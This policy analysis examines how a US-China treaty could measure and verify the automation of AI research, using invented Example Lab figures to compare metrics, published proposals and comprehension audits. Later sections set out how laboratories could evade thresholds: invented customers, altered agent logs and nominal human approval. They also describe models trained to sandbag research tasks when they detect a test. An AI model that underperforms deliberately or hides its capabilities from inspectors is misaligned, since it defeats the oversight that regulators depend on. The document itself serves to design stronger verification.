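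Chan and colleagues propose using software that classifies what is on researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time. They would treat a shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their work as strong evidence of automation. Such software can't record someone thinking on a walk, and staff may object to the surveillance. A change in the company's priorities could also change how researchers spend their time.

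A more awkward problem is that the share of staff time spent on agents can fall as well as rise as AI improves. At Example Lab, work that used to take an hour now takes 0.25 hours of staff time, with 0.1 hours spent on tasks that AI doesn't do and 0.15 on tasks that it does. If staff spend those 0.15 hours directing and checking agents, agents take up 60% of their time. If a better model made AI's tasks 24 times as fast as before automation, rather than 6 times, staff would get through about 7 times as much work as they would without AI, but agents would take up only 27% of their time. A laboratory that had just started using agents might report the same 27%.

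Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI has noticed that attendance fell in 2026 because researchers now take these problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

The capital share is the part of AI R&D spending that goes on computing power rather than on staff and other costs:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

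Chan and colleagues consider it easy to report because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes. They expect it to rise as AI replaces people, but warn that large training runs, chip prices or waste can also change it. If Example Lab uses all 200,000 of its chips for R&D at the prices above and has no other costs, it spends $4 billion a year on chips and $0.8 billion on people.

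| Change at Example Lab (invented figures) | Capital share afterwards | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | None |
| Chip prices halve | 71% | None |
| Pay doubles | 71% | None |
| 200 people leave and the company replaces none of them | 86% | None |
| The company adds 100,000 chips for training | 88% | None |
| The company turns off its agents and uses their chips for training | 83% | Ends it |

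Chips already account for 83% of spending, so even dismissing the entire staff would raise that share only to 100%. The share would be more useful alongside a record of what the chips were doing.

Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics, unlike benchmarks, measure automation that has already happened. They also expect that automating the last task that needs people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing these metrics.

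### What a rival could see from outside

A foreign government can't watch a company's agents at work, and it knows OpenAI's ratio only because the company chose to publish it. Human labour is easier to observe. Chan and colleagues note that anyone can estimate headcount and hiring trends from public sources such as LinkedIn.

Job listings show which skills a company wants, and a shift from advertising for junior programmers to advertising for people who supervise agents would be notable. But a listing costs almost nothing to post, and the company may never fill the job. California requires employers to include a pay range in job listings, and the US Department of Labor publishes the wages employers offer when they apply to hire skilled foreign workers. Neither source covers shares, which can make up most of a leading researcher's pay. The US government would learn less about Chinese laboratories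 from such sources, partly because LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023.

Large layoffs are harder to hide. If Example Lab were in California and dismissed its 1,000 researchers, it would have to give 60 days' notice, and the state would publish the notice. A company that had automated its research could avoid layoffs by moving researchers to its product teams or letting them stay. Departures to competitors are also visible, but researchers leave for better pay or because they disagree with their managers, not only because they have run out of useful work.

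These signs could help to correct a false alarm, since a company that still competes for researchers at very high pay probably still needs them. The signs are much less useful as a warning, because researchers may be most valuable shortly before AI takes over their last tasks. A company could also hide its automation cheaply by continuing to hire. Another 100 researchers would cost Example Lab $80 million a year, or 2% of what it spends on chips.

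## Measuring the computing power used by research agents

A company can keep employing researchers it no longer needs, but it can't run 40,000 research agents without chips. A treaty could therefore measure research-agent compute, the computing power an organisation uses to run AI systems on its own AI R&D. Chips are physical objects, like the centrifuges in the Iran deal, but they have several uses, and an inspector would have to know how each chip was being used.

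### How a laboratory divides its chips

AI companies use their chips mainly to train new models, run experiments on how best to train the next one, run research agents, and serve customers. Research agents and customers both use inference, which means running finished models, but Chan and colleagues put coding and research agents in a separate category, "internal inference".

Automation should move chips towards internal inference because agents, unlike people, need chips to work. Growth alone would also lead a company to run more agents, so Chan and colleagues would compare internal inference with the inference that serves customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if only internal inference doubles, its research has probably become more automated. The comparison can still mislead, for example when a popular new product suddenly takes up a lot of chips.

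The best public estimates don't separate out research agents. They divide computing power only between R&D and serving customers.

| Company and year | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% ($5 billion) | 26% ($1.8 billion) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% ($4.1 billion) | 40% ($2.7 billion) |

Epoch AI based the 2024 estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so its figure for the last quarter is a projection. The estimate leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The even split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* puts inference at 40% for the period when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's own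 projections. The data are better for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

The share of OpenAI's computing that went to R&D fell from about three-quarters to about half in a year when coding agents were coming into wide use, because serving customers grew faster than research. A rival that expected automation to raise the R&D share would have drawn the wrong conclusion. If a company recorded its own agents under "inference", automation could make its reported R&D share fall. A treaty would need a separate figure for the computing used by research agents, which companies could calculate but don't publish.

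### An amount, a share or a floor

Some earlier calculations assumed that Example Lab, the invented company, used all 200,000 of its chips for research. Suppose instead that it uses 100,000 to serve customers, 70,000 for experiments, 10,000 to train models for release and 20,000 to run research agents.

An absolute cap would limit the number of chips that may run research agents, for example to 20,000. A share cap would limit the agents to a fraction of the company's chips, such as 10%. A floor on outside use would require the company to devote at least a certain fraction of its chips, such as 50%, to customers, and would not mention agents. Example Lab barely meets all three limits today, but changes at the company would affect its compliance with each one differently.

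| Change at Example Lab (invented figures) | Breaks the cap of 20,000 chips? | Breaks the 10% share cap? | Breaks the 50% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles its chips for every use | Yes | No | No |
| It adds 100,000 chips for training and 10,000 for agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| It moves the 70,000 experiment chips to agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| It loses half its customers and leaves their chips idle | No | No | Yes |

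Only the absolute cap would stop the agents from taking up more chips as the company grows, so it is the best of the three for a rival who worries about the size of the fleet. However, the same cap would affect countries with different chip supplies very differently. A company can stay under a share cap by buying chips for something else. The floor would let Example Lab hand all its experiment chips to agents, yet it would penalise the lab for losing customers. Its great advantage is that inspectors would only have to recognise customers' use, not decide what counts as a research agent.

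### What the published proposals would limit

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring American companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and agents. The 70% minimum is meant to let companies keep earning money while they do less research. The proposal is mainly for domestic law, but the group recommends broadly similar measures for an international agreement.

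Under the publication rule, auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, the problem that made a simple exemption for safety research easy to abuse. A company that used the chips covered by the rule to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best code out of its safety work, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore set the floor at around 5% of a company's computing power at first, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on making models more capable. Auditors could approve some redactions, and the floor would rise to 25% once the rules worked. Even then, the group assumes in its model that the published research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's computing power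 on them.

At Example Lab, 5% is 10,000 chips, which would have to do the work that 100,000 do now. If the lab stopped all other research and used these chips only to run agents, it would have 20,000 agents, half as many as today. For a bigger company, 5% can be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that is about 87,000, not far below the 103,000 that OpenAI had in total two years earlier.

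The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage would slow progress most while models are still fairly weak, when the extra time is worth less. It would adjust the floors as auditors measured what the models could do. It also proposes alternatives, including a limit on which models may do research and a temporary floor of 100% for customers, which would amount to a pause.

The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, instead proposes limiting R&D compute directly. Each company would have a yearly cap on its total R&D compute, a tax that rose as it approached the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run. The post doesn't specify the numbers. It targets all R&D because final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute, by one estimate for OpenAI, and most new algorithms come out of the rest. The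 cap suits dangers that could arrive suddenly, while the tax suits harms that grow gradually, because companies can pay to continue the most valuable research. The limit on training runs is a backstop, since a company would have trouble passing off an enormous run as something else.

Suppose a chip costs Example Lab $20,000 a year, and the first 50,000 R&D chips are free of tax, the next 25,000 are taxed at 20% and the 25,000 after that at 50%, with a ban on any more. With 100,000 R&D chips, the lab would pay $350 million in tax on top of the $2 billion the chips cost. The tax is probably the weakest part of the scheme between rival states, because a government that wanted its laboratory to win could return the money as a subsidy. The cap on R&D chips would limit the pace of research but wouldn't measure automation, because Example Lab could stop running experiments designed by its staff,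 use those chips for more agents and still have 100,000 R&D chips.

The draft treaty by MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, focuses on training. It measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

| Activity | Limit | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ |
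| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Prevents large changes to models that anyone can already download |
| Any training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | Models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
| Linking chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities | Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many |

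The last limit supports the others because a cluster small enough to go undeclared would be too slow to be practical for a forbidden run. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training on scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban outright. The MIRI team regrets these restrictions but considers them necessary, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could do in a week.

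The draft would let companies keep using existing models in monitored facilities, so it does not cap the computing power that runs research agents. Its authors thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, controls would have to cover inference as well as training. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work. If the treaty took effect now as drafted, today's agents could keep running. The parties would have to rely on interviews, auditors and whistleblowers to learn whether the agents were doing forbidden research.

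### More agents from the same chips

A fixed number of chips can support more research each year. If Example Lab halved the computing power each agent needs, its 20,000 chips would run 80,000 agents instead of 40,000. The lab would still comply with an absolute cap, a share cap or a floor, because it would be using each chip for the same purpose as before.

Gains nearly this large are already happening. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.77 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

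The "H100-equivalent" in MIRI's draft rates a chip by how fast it does arithmetic, but running an agent also takes a lot of fast memory, and newer chips tend to have more of it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open one. So even a government that knew exactly how many chips a rival had might misjudge the number of agents by a factor of five, and by far more if it didn't know which model the rival was running.

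Drafters could respond with a cap that tightens on a schedule. If *g* is the yearly growth in the number of agents that a unit of computing power can run, then

cap after *t* years = starting cap ÷ *g*^*t*

The table uses 1.77 for *g* and counts chips by today's computing power.

| Years after the start | Agents under a fixed cap of 20,000 chips | Tightening cap, in chips | Agents under the tightening cap |
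|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 71,000 | 11,300 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 125,000 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 222,000 | 3,600 | 40,000 |

The last column is only as accurate as the guess about *g*. If the true figure were 2, Example Lab would have about 58,000 agents after three years. If it were 1.4, the lab would have only about 20,000, and its government could fairly complain. The schedule also doesn't account for quality, so 40,000 agents running on a better model would still do more research.

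A schedule in the treaty itself would have a political advantage, because the limit would tighten until the United States and China both agreed to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to agree.

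Some limits on computing power can't keep being lowered for long. If the threshold for monitoring chips had to fall threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, it would drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The MIRI team would rather stop the research that improves the algorithms.

felipecalerof prefers caps that rise slowly. Under a strict limit, chips and algorithms keep improving while companies can't fully use them, and the gap between what they may do and what they could do gets wider. This "overhang" makes cheating more tempting and could release a burst of progress if the limit ended. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, which could leave a great deal of computing power available for research if they collapsed. Its own floor shows why. With 70% of Example Lab's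 chips serving customers, the company could cut those customers off and use the 140,000 chips to run another 280,000 agents, perhaps within hours. A floor on outside use therefore gives nothing like the year's warning that the Iran deal provided.

### Telling one use from another

Both kinds of cap require someone to decide which chips are running research agents. Example Lab might test a new model, have it write practice problems for its successor, let an accountant use it to ask about an invoice, or have it choose experiments. In each case the chips run a finished model and produce tokens. Much of training now looks similar, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts many problems before the software adjusts it. Companies also process many requests together, so one chip may be serving a customer and a research agent at once.

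Company records make it possible to separate some of these uses. Computing power is expensive, so companies probably track it closely. Chan and colleagues suggest using one program to label the jobs on a company's clusters and another to label its logs of internal AI use. But companies organise their work differently, and they may disagree about whether the same work is an evaluation or an experiment.

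felipecalerof offers a broad principle, which is that computing power counts as R&D if the company controls it or pays for it and the output helps its R&D. This would include the tests, the practice problems and any agents the company rented from someone else, but not the accountant's question. The post would add up all the operations, including those in failed runs, because a total in dollars or chip-hours is easier to manipulate.

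The definition of research-agent compute can change the result as much as a year or two of better technology. Suppose that 15,000 of Example Lab's 70,000 experiment chips are running models to test them and another 15,000 are running models to write training data. The lab's research-agent compute is 20,000 chips on a narrow definition and 50,000 on a wide one that includes both uses. If the treaty set a cap of 30,000, the two governments could agree on what every chip was doing and still disagree about whether the lab had broken the treaty.

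The safest counting rule is probably to treat all internal inference as research unless the company can show otherwise, and to set the cap high enough to allow for that. SALT II put a similar burden on the Soviet Union, which had to show that its tanker aircraft were not bombers. Under this rule, Example Lab would count as using 50,000 chips, plus any used for internal work such as accounting, until it showed inspectors that some were not used for research. It would have little to gain from relabelling agents as tests or data generators, since all three would count.

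A rival can estimate how much computing power a company has much better than how the company uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert the megawatts that OpenAI discloses into a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold and the power each type needs. For the end of 2025, this gives a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A power meter might reveal more about how a company uses its chips. Fist and colleagues note that large training runs tend to draw more power, in big synchronised peaks, while inference draws less and more steadily, though a company might be able to disguise one as the other. But research agents and customers both use inference,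 so even an accurate reading might not separate them. The total number of chips does at least limit how many agents a company can run. With 200,000 chips and two agents on each, Example Lab can't run more than 400,000 agents today, and a company with only 500 such chips couldn't run more than 1,000.

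## Human sign-off and other ways to evade a threshold

A laboratory with 200,000 chips can't easily hide its size, but it can mislead inspectors about how it does its research. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate their automation if they feared government intervention. Under a treaty they would have good reason to fear it, and their own government might help them mislead inspectors. Evasion can be expensive or slow down a laboratory's research, and it usually requires people to keep a secret. The more people know the secret, the more likely it is that one of them will talk.

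### Approval in fifteen seconds

Human sign-off may be a way to evade a threshold without breaking the rule. Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems may not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company couldn't avoid it by arguing that its models only build successors. The statement came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese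 officials were enthusiastic about the statement.

Few definitions in this field have had such support in both countries, but the statement doesn't specify what counts as approval. Suppose the agents at the fictional Example Lab make 96,000 changes a day to code, data and experiment settings, most of which the company never merges. If fifty employees divide the approvals equally over an eight-hour day, each has 1,920 changes to approve and 15 seconds for each one. Every change then has explicit human approval, although the employees couldn't have understood many of them in that time. The word "assistance" adds little, because an employee who starts the agents in the morning has assisted them.

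The 50 employees would cost $40 million a year, or 1% of what Example Lab spends on chips, and the company wouldn't have to keep anything secret. It might not even intend to evade the rule. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Staff can also hand the checking to AI. *Agentic Code Review*, by addyo, cites a GitHub report that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involves an agent.

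A treaty could set a minimum review time. If the minimum were ten minutes per change, Example Lab would need 2,000 reviewers, twice its whole research staff, or would have to limit its agents to 2,400 changes a day. But the lab could bundle the changes into 2,400 packages of 40, and the same 50 people could spend ten minutes on each package, which is again 15 seconds per change. To prevent this, the minimum would have to increase with the size of the change. Even then, the time spent wouldn't show whether anyone had read the change.

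Reviewers could check each change more carefully if fewer changes needed approval. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report which actions AI may take alone and which need human approval, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. If only 200 of Example Lab's daily changes needed approval, its 50 reviewers could spend two hours on each. The company could try to avoid the approval requirement, for example by splitting a large experiment into several small ones, but the software that assigns jobs to chips would record them all. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may not follow its list in practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or give "perfunctory" approval.

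They would also have staff fill in a form when making each high-stakes decision, stating whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since people might accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations because they don't read them or because the recommendations are good. Inspectors could find out which by planting a few bad recommendations. If staff approved those as readily as the rest, their approval would be a weak check on the AI.

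### Auditing what the staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. An audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge spend an extended period at the company and learn its systems, much as a new engineer would.
2. They follow its code, experiments and planned releases, and look for signs of inattention, such as fewer comments from reviewers.
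3. They choose a piece of work, sometimes at random. It might be a finished experiment or a new training method, and could contain hundreds of separate changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.
4. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find files but not to answer questions.
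5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company can't release any system that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands it. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
6. A review board follows the results over time and checks that auditors are grading consistently.

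At least one person must be able to answer each important question about the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that.

One of the paper's invented cases shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. Agents wrote about 70% of a program that runs experiments and promotes the best model to other teams. The team explained the program's design well, but when an auditor asked what happened to runs that stopped early, the team leader wrongly said the program excluded them. It filled in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knew whether one had, and the team failed the audit. People had reviewed every change to the program, and the usual quality measures had looked healthy throughout.

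If a fraction *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 25%, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With *f* at 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Measuring how common failures are is much harder than finding one. If the failure rate were 25%, an estimate from 17 audits would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise for a numerical threshold. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at a company. They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take three months, with about 1,000 hours of work for the auditors and 150 for the staff.

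They did measure how closely people review code in public AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations, and compared those from the first three months of 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of submission, so that older pull requests had no extra time to receive them. "Bulk accounts" are the 42 accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter studied.

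| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Bulk accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People were still reviewing most changes from ordinary accounts, but they made fewer than half as many comments per line. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. The monthly figures, excluding bulk accounts, imply that reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines.

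Cleaner code or large computer-generated files could also reduce comments per line. The fall in reviews for bulk accounts is uncertain too. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI. Still, if attention per line can fall this far in projects where nobody was trying to get around a treaty, a count of approvals is weak evidence of human control.

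The audits have a more basic limitation as a test of automation, because people can understand work they did nothing to direct. Example Lab could let its agents choose and run every experiment while the staff studied the results each week, and the staff would pass. The audits would still make nominal approval take much more time, since people would have to learn what the agents had done. Staff might also cram before a meeting. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work at the time of approval, but agents could write convincing notes to serve as that evidence. Auditors also would not see a project that the company hid from them.

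### Changing the records

A company could lower its task share by making small changes in who does what. AI does 54 of Example Lab's 60 kinds of research task, or 90%. To get below a threshold of 85%, the company could nominally give four of those tasks back to people. One employee per task would formally make the decisions but accept whatever the agents suggested. This would bring the share down to 83% and cost $3.2 million a year in salaries. Splitting each of the six human tasks in two, as described earlier, would be even cheaper, but a fixed list of tasks would prevent it. To detect the nominal jobs, inspectors would have to draw their own sample of work records and check whether the four employees ever changed anything the agents suggested.

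Misreporting who wrote the code takes almost no effort, since nobody has to retype it. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI's work from notes that coding tools attach to changes, the accounts of known agents, and the names agents give to their branches (working copies of a codebase). Some tools leave no note unless the user asks for one. Programmers can also combine many changes into one before merging them, a common practice that erases the notes.

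Suppose Example Lab wanted to lower its reported share of AI-written code from 90% to 50%. It would have to put human names on 400,000 of the million lines it merges each month. With 1,000 researchers and 20 working days, that is 20 lines a day for each person, which would look normal. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the merged code with logs of what the agents wrote, unless the company had deleted or altered the logs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a cryptographically signed record of a company's code for later audit. If the treaty extended this to the agents' logs, the company would have to falsify them before signing, without knowing which parts inspectors would ask to see.

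A company can hide a research speedup by exaggerating what its staff would achieve without AI. If Example Lab claimed that its staff would manage 6.7 points of improvement a year by themselves, rather than 5, its reported speedup would fall from 2 to 1.5.

It could also choose a convenient estimate of how much faster staff speed up overall progress, because informed people disagree widely about it. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain it had seen, or roughly a 40-fold gain. Redwood guessed that a gain of about fivefold would be enough. In the formula used earlier, Example Lab's fourfold gain gives a speedup of 1.3 by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 by Redwood's. A company could cite the lower figure without lying. The remedy is to set the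 baseline and the formula in the treaty before any laboratory is close to the threshold.

### Idle staff, false customers and hidden sites

Hiring idle staff would lower a laboratory's labour ratio but wouldn't help it in a removal test. To cut its ratio by hours from 120 to 60, Example Lab would have to hire 1,000 people. They would cost $800 million a year, a fifth of what the lab spends on chips, and all of them would know they had nothing to do. Inspectors could interview them, and some might come forward for a reward. Scher suggests the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. It offers 10–30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

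A minimum on outside use, such as the 50% discussed earlier, gives a company a reason to invent customers. Suppose Example Lab sets up a friendly firm, which rents the 20,000 research-agent chips and sends back the results. The lab can now report that 60% of its chips serve customers, up from 50%. The lab could then move another 20,000 chips from real customers to research and still report 50%. The friendly firm would pay with the lab's own money, so the lab would mainly lose the sales to those real customers.

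The AI Futures Project worries about a similar scheme, in which an outside firm uses a company's models to produce training data and sells the data back to the company. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data retained from customers' use of their models. Auditors with a trusted employee's access would check compliance, and could trace payments and look for results coming back to the company.

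Scher also considers software that reads what people ask the models and flags AI research. Users might disguise their requests, and the company would have to prove that the software had seen everything. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used electrical measurements to detect training hidden among customer-type work. Such measurements can't replace the software, because research agents and customers both run finished models.

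A company could also move its research to a contractor or another country. Renting is cheap, but it gives outsiders access to the company's best models. The work would also still count as the company's under the rule suggested earlier. A secret site would avoid the count, and small experiments are almost impossible to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop.

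Moving all 20,000 research-agent chips would be much harder. Example Lab would pay at least $400 million a year for a second set of chips, plus the cost of a hidden building and its power supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites in satellite and infrared images and in the records of companies that supply data centres. It also suggests that inspectors check the designs of declared buildings for hidden rooms. A company could instead spread the chips over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can increasingly combine small amounts of computing power for large workloads.

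Inspectors may find a secret project's results more easily than its site. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the project would probably want to test its ideas on big clusters, which the treaty would monitor. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on those clusters for undeclared methods. This wouldn't work if the project also did its large training runs in secret.

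Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, especially after AI becomes good at research. Until then, a secret project also needs rare experts, whose absence a rival might notice. A government can protect such a project much better than a company can, because it can pay for the chips, restrict the airspace and imprison anyone who talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever used this right.

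### Holding back in tests

People in the field call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A company could train a model to do badly on research tasks when it detects a test, or give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. The first method takes some extra training and a few trusted engineers. The 2024 Dialogues statement rules out AI systems that can consistently mislead regulators about whether they might cross its other red lines.

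The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on AI research tasks, which may reveal hidden abilities, and use AI auditors to search the company's research for attempts to train the model to underperform. These checks require access to the model and the research records, so they can't help with a model that inspectors don't know about. Scher would treat a test score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and warns that models increasingly recognise tests.

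A company could also use nominal approval to make its research look less automated in a removal test. If Example Lab's agents couldn't start an experiment without an employee's password, research would stop when the staff left. The measured slowdown would be 100%, but it would be 40% if the agents had the password. Inspectors could prevent this by giving the agents every permission the staff had before the trial began.

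### Ranking the measures by cost of evasion

The table lists the measures by how much they cost to evade, starting with the most expensive. It assumes that the treaty fixes the task list, the baseline and the units, and that inspectors can see internal records and models. The costs are for the invented Example Lab.

| Rank | Measure | Cheapest way to evade it | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
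| 1 | Research-agent compute | Invent a customer | False contracts, payments and logs for every chip involved, or at least $400 million a year for hidden chips |
| 2 | Research speedup | Show inspectors a weaker model | A deception to repeat with every new model, and lost sales if customers get the weaker model too |
| 3 | Labour ratio, by hours | Leave agents out of the logs | False logs that still match the activity of the chips |
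| 4 | Removal test | Handicap the agents during the trial | A few engineers, and the risk that inspectors on site will notice |
| 5 | Human approval | Have 50 people approve everything | $40 million a year and no secrecy |
| 6 | Task share | Return four tasks to people in name | $3.2 million a year and little secrecy |
| 7 | Code share | Remove the traces of AI | Almost nothing |

Computing power comes first because an evader has to account for physical objects that inspectors can count. Speedup is second because the laboratory wants faster progress, and it gains less from better models if it has to hide them. Having to hide them matters less to a government that wants the models for its own use. If the parties left the baseline open to argument, speedup would fall to the bottom of the list, since a company could evade the threshold with an optimistic estimate of what its staff could do without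 AI.

The labour ratio is also partly tied to the chips, because 20,000 busy chips imply a lot of agent-hours. But a company could claim that its agents spent much of the time waiting for experiments to finish, so the labour ratio ranks below compute. A removal test lasts only a few months, so a company has to deceive inspectors for much less time.

A company can evade the last three measures by changing its paperwork or giving people nominal jobs, while its research continues at nearly full speed. Comprehension audits would move human approval up the list by making it more expensive to evade. If Example Lab's staff had to spend half their time studying what the agents had done, the company would lose staff time worth $400 million a year in salaries, ten times the cost of the 50 people who approve everything.

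## Unequal effects on the United States and China, and what they could agree on

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want to know whose laboratories the threshold would stop first. American and Chinese developers have different amounts of hardware, staff and know-how, so the same threshold could stop one country's laboratories years before the other's.

### What each country has

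The biggest difference is in chips. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, citing their own research, which was unpublished as of August 2026. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have widened the gap in chip production to between 50 and 100 times. Chinese developers narrow the gap in computing power by buying chips that Washington has approved for sale, such as Nvidia's H200, by using smuggled chips, and possibly by ordering from foundries through firms in third countries. They also rent computing power abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model that summer, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

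A new US rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to such rentals entirely.

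Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. Much of Chinese developers' progress has come from methods that American researchers discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fist and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead, though the companies behind such estimates have an interest in a high number.

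China is probably closest to parity in research staff. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China. About 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States, though these figures are now four years old.

Much less is known about automation at Chinese developers than at American ones. The task ratings, code shares and agent-workdays in earlier sections all came from American companies. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, so a foreign government can test what those models can do. But the weights don't show how many copies a developer runs for its own research.

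### A second laboratory

Suppose a rival to Example Lab, called Second Lab, has fewer chips and more people. Example Lab resembles a leading American company and Second Lab a Chinese one, but both companies and all their figures are invented.

| | Example Lab | Second Lab |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips running research agents | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of chips running research agents | 10% | 50% |
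| Research agents, at two per chip | 40,000 | 40,000 |
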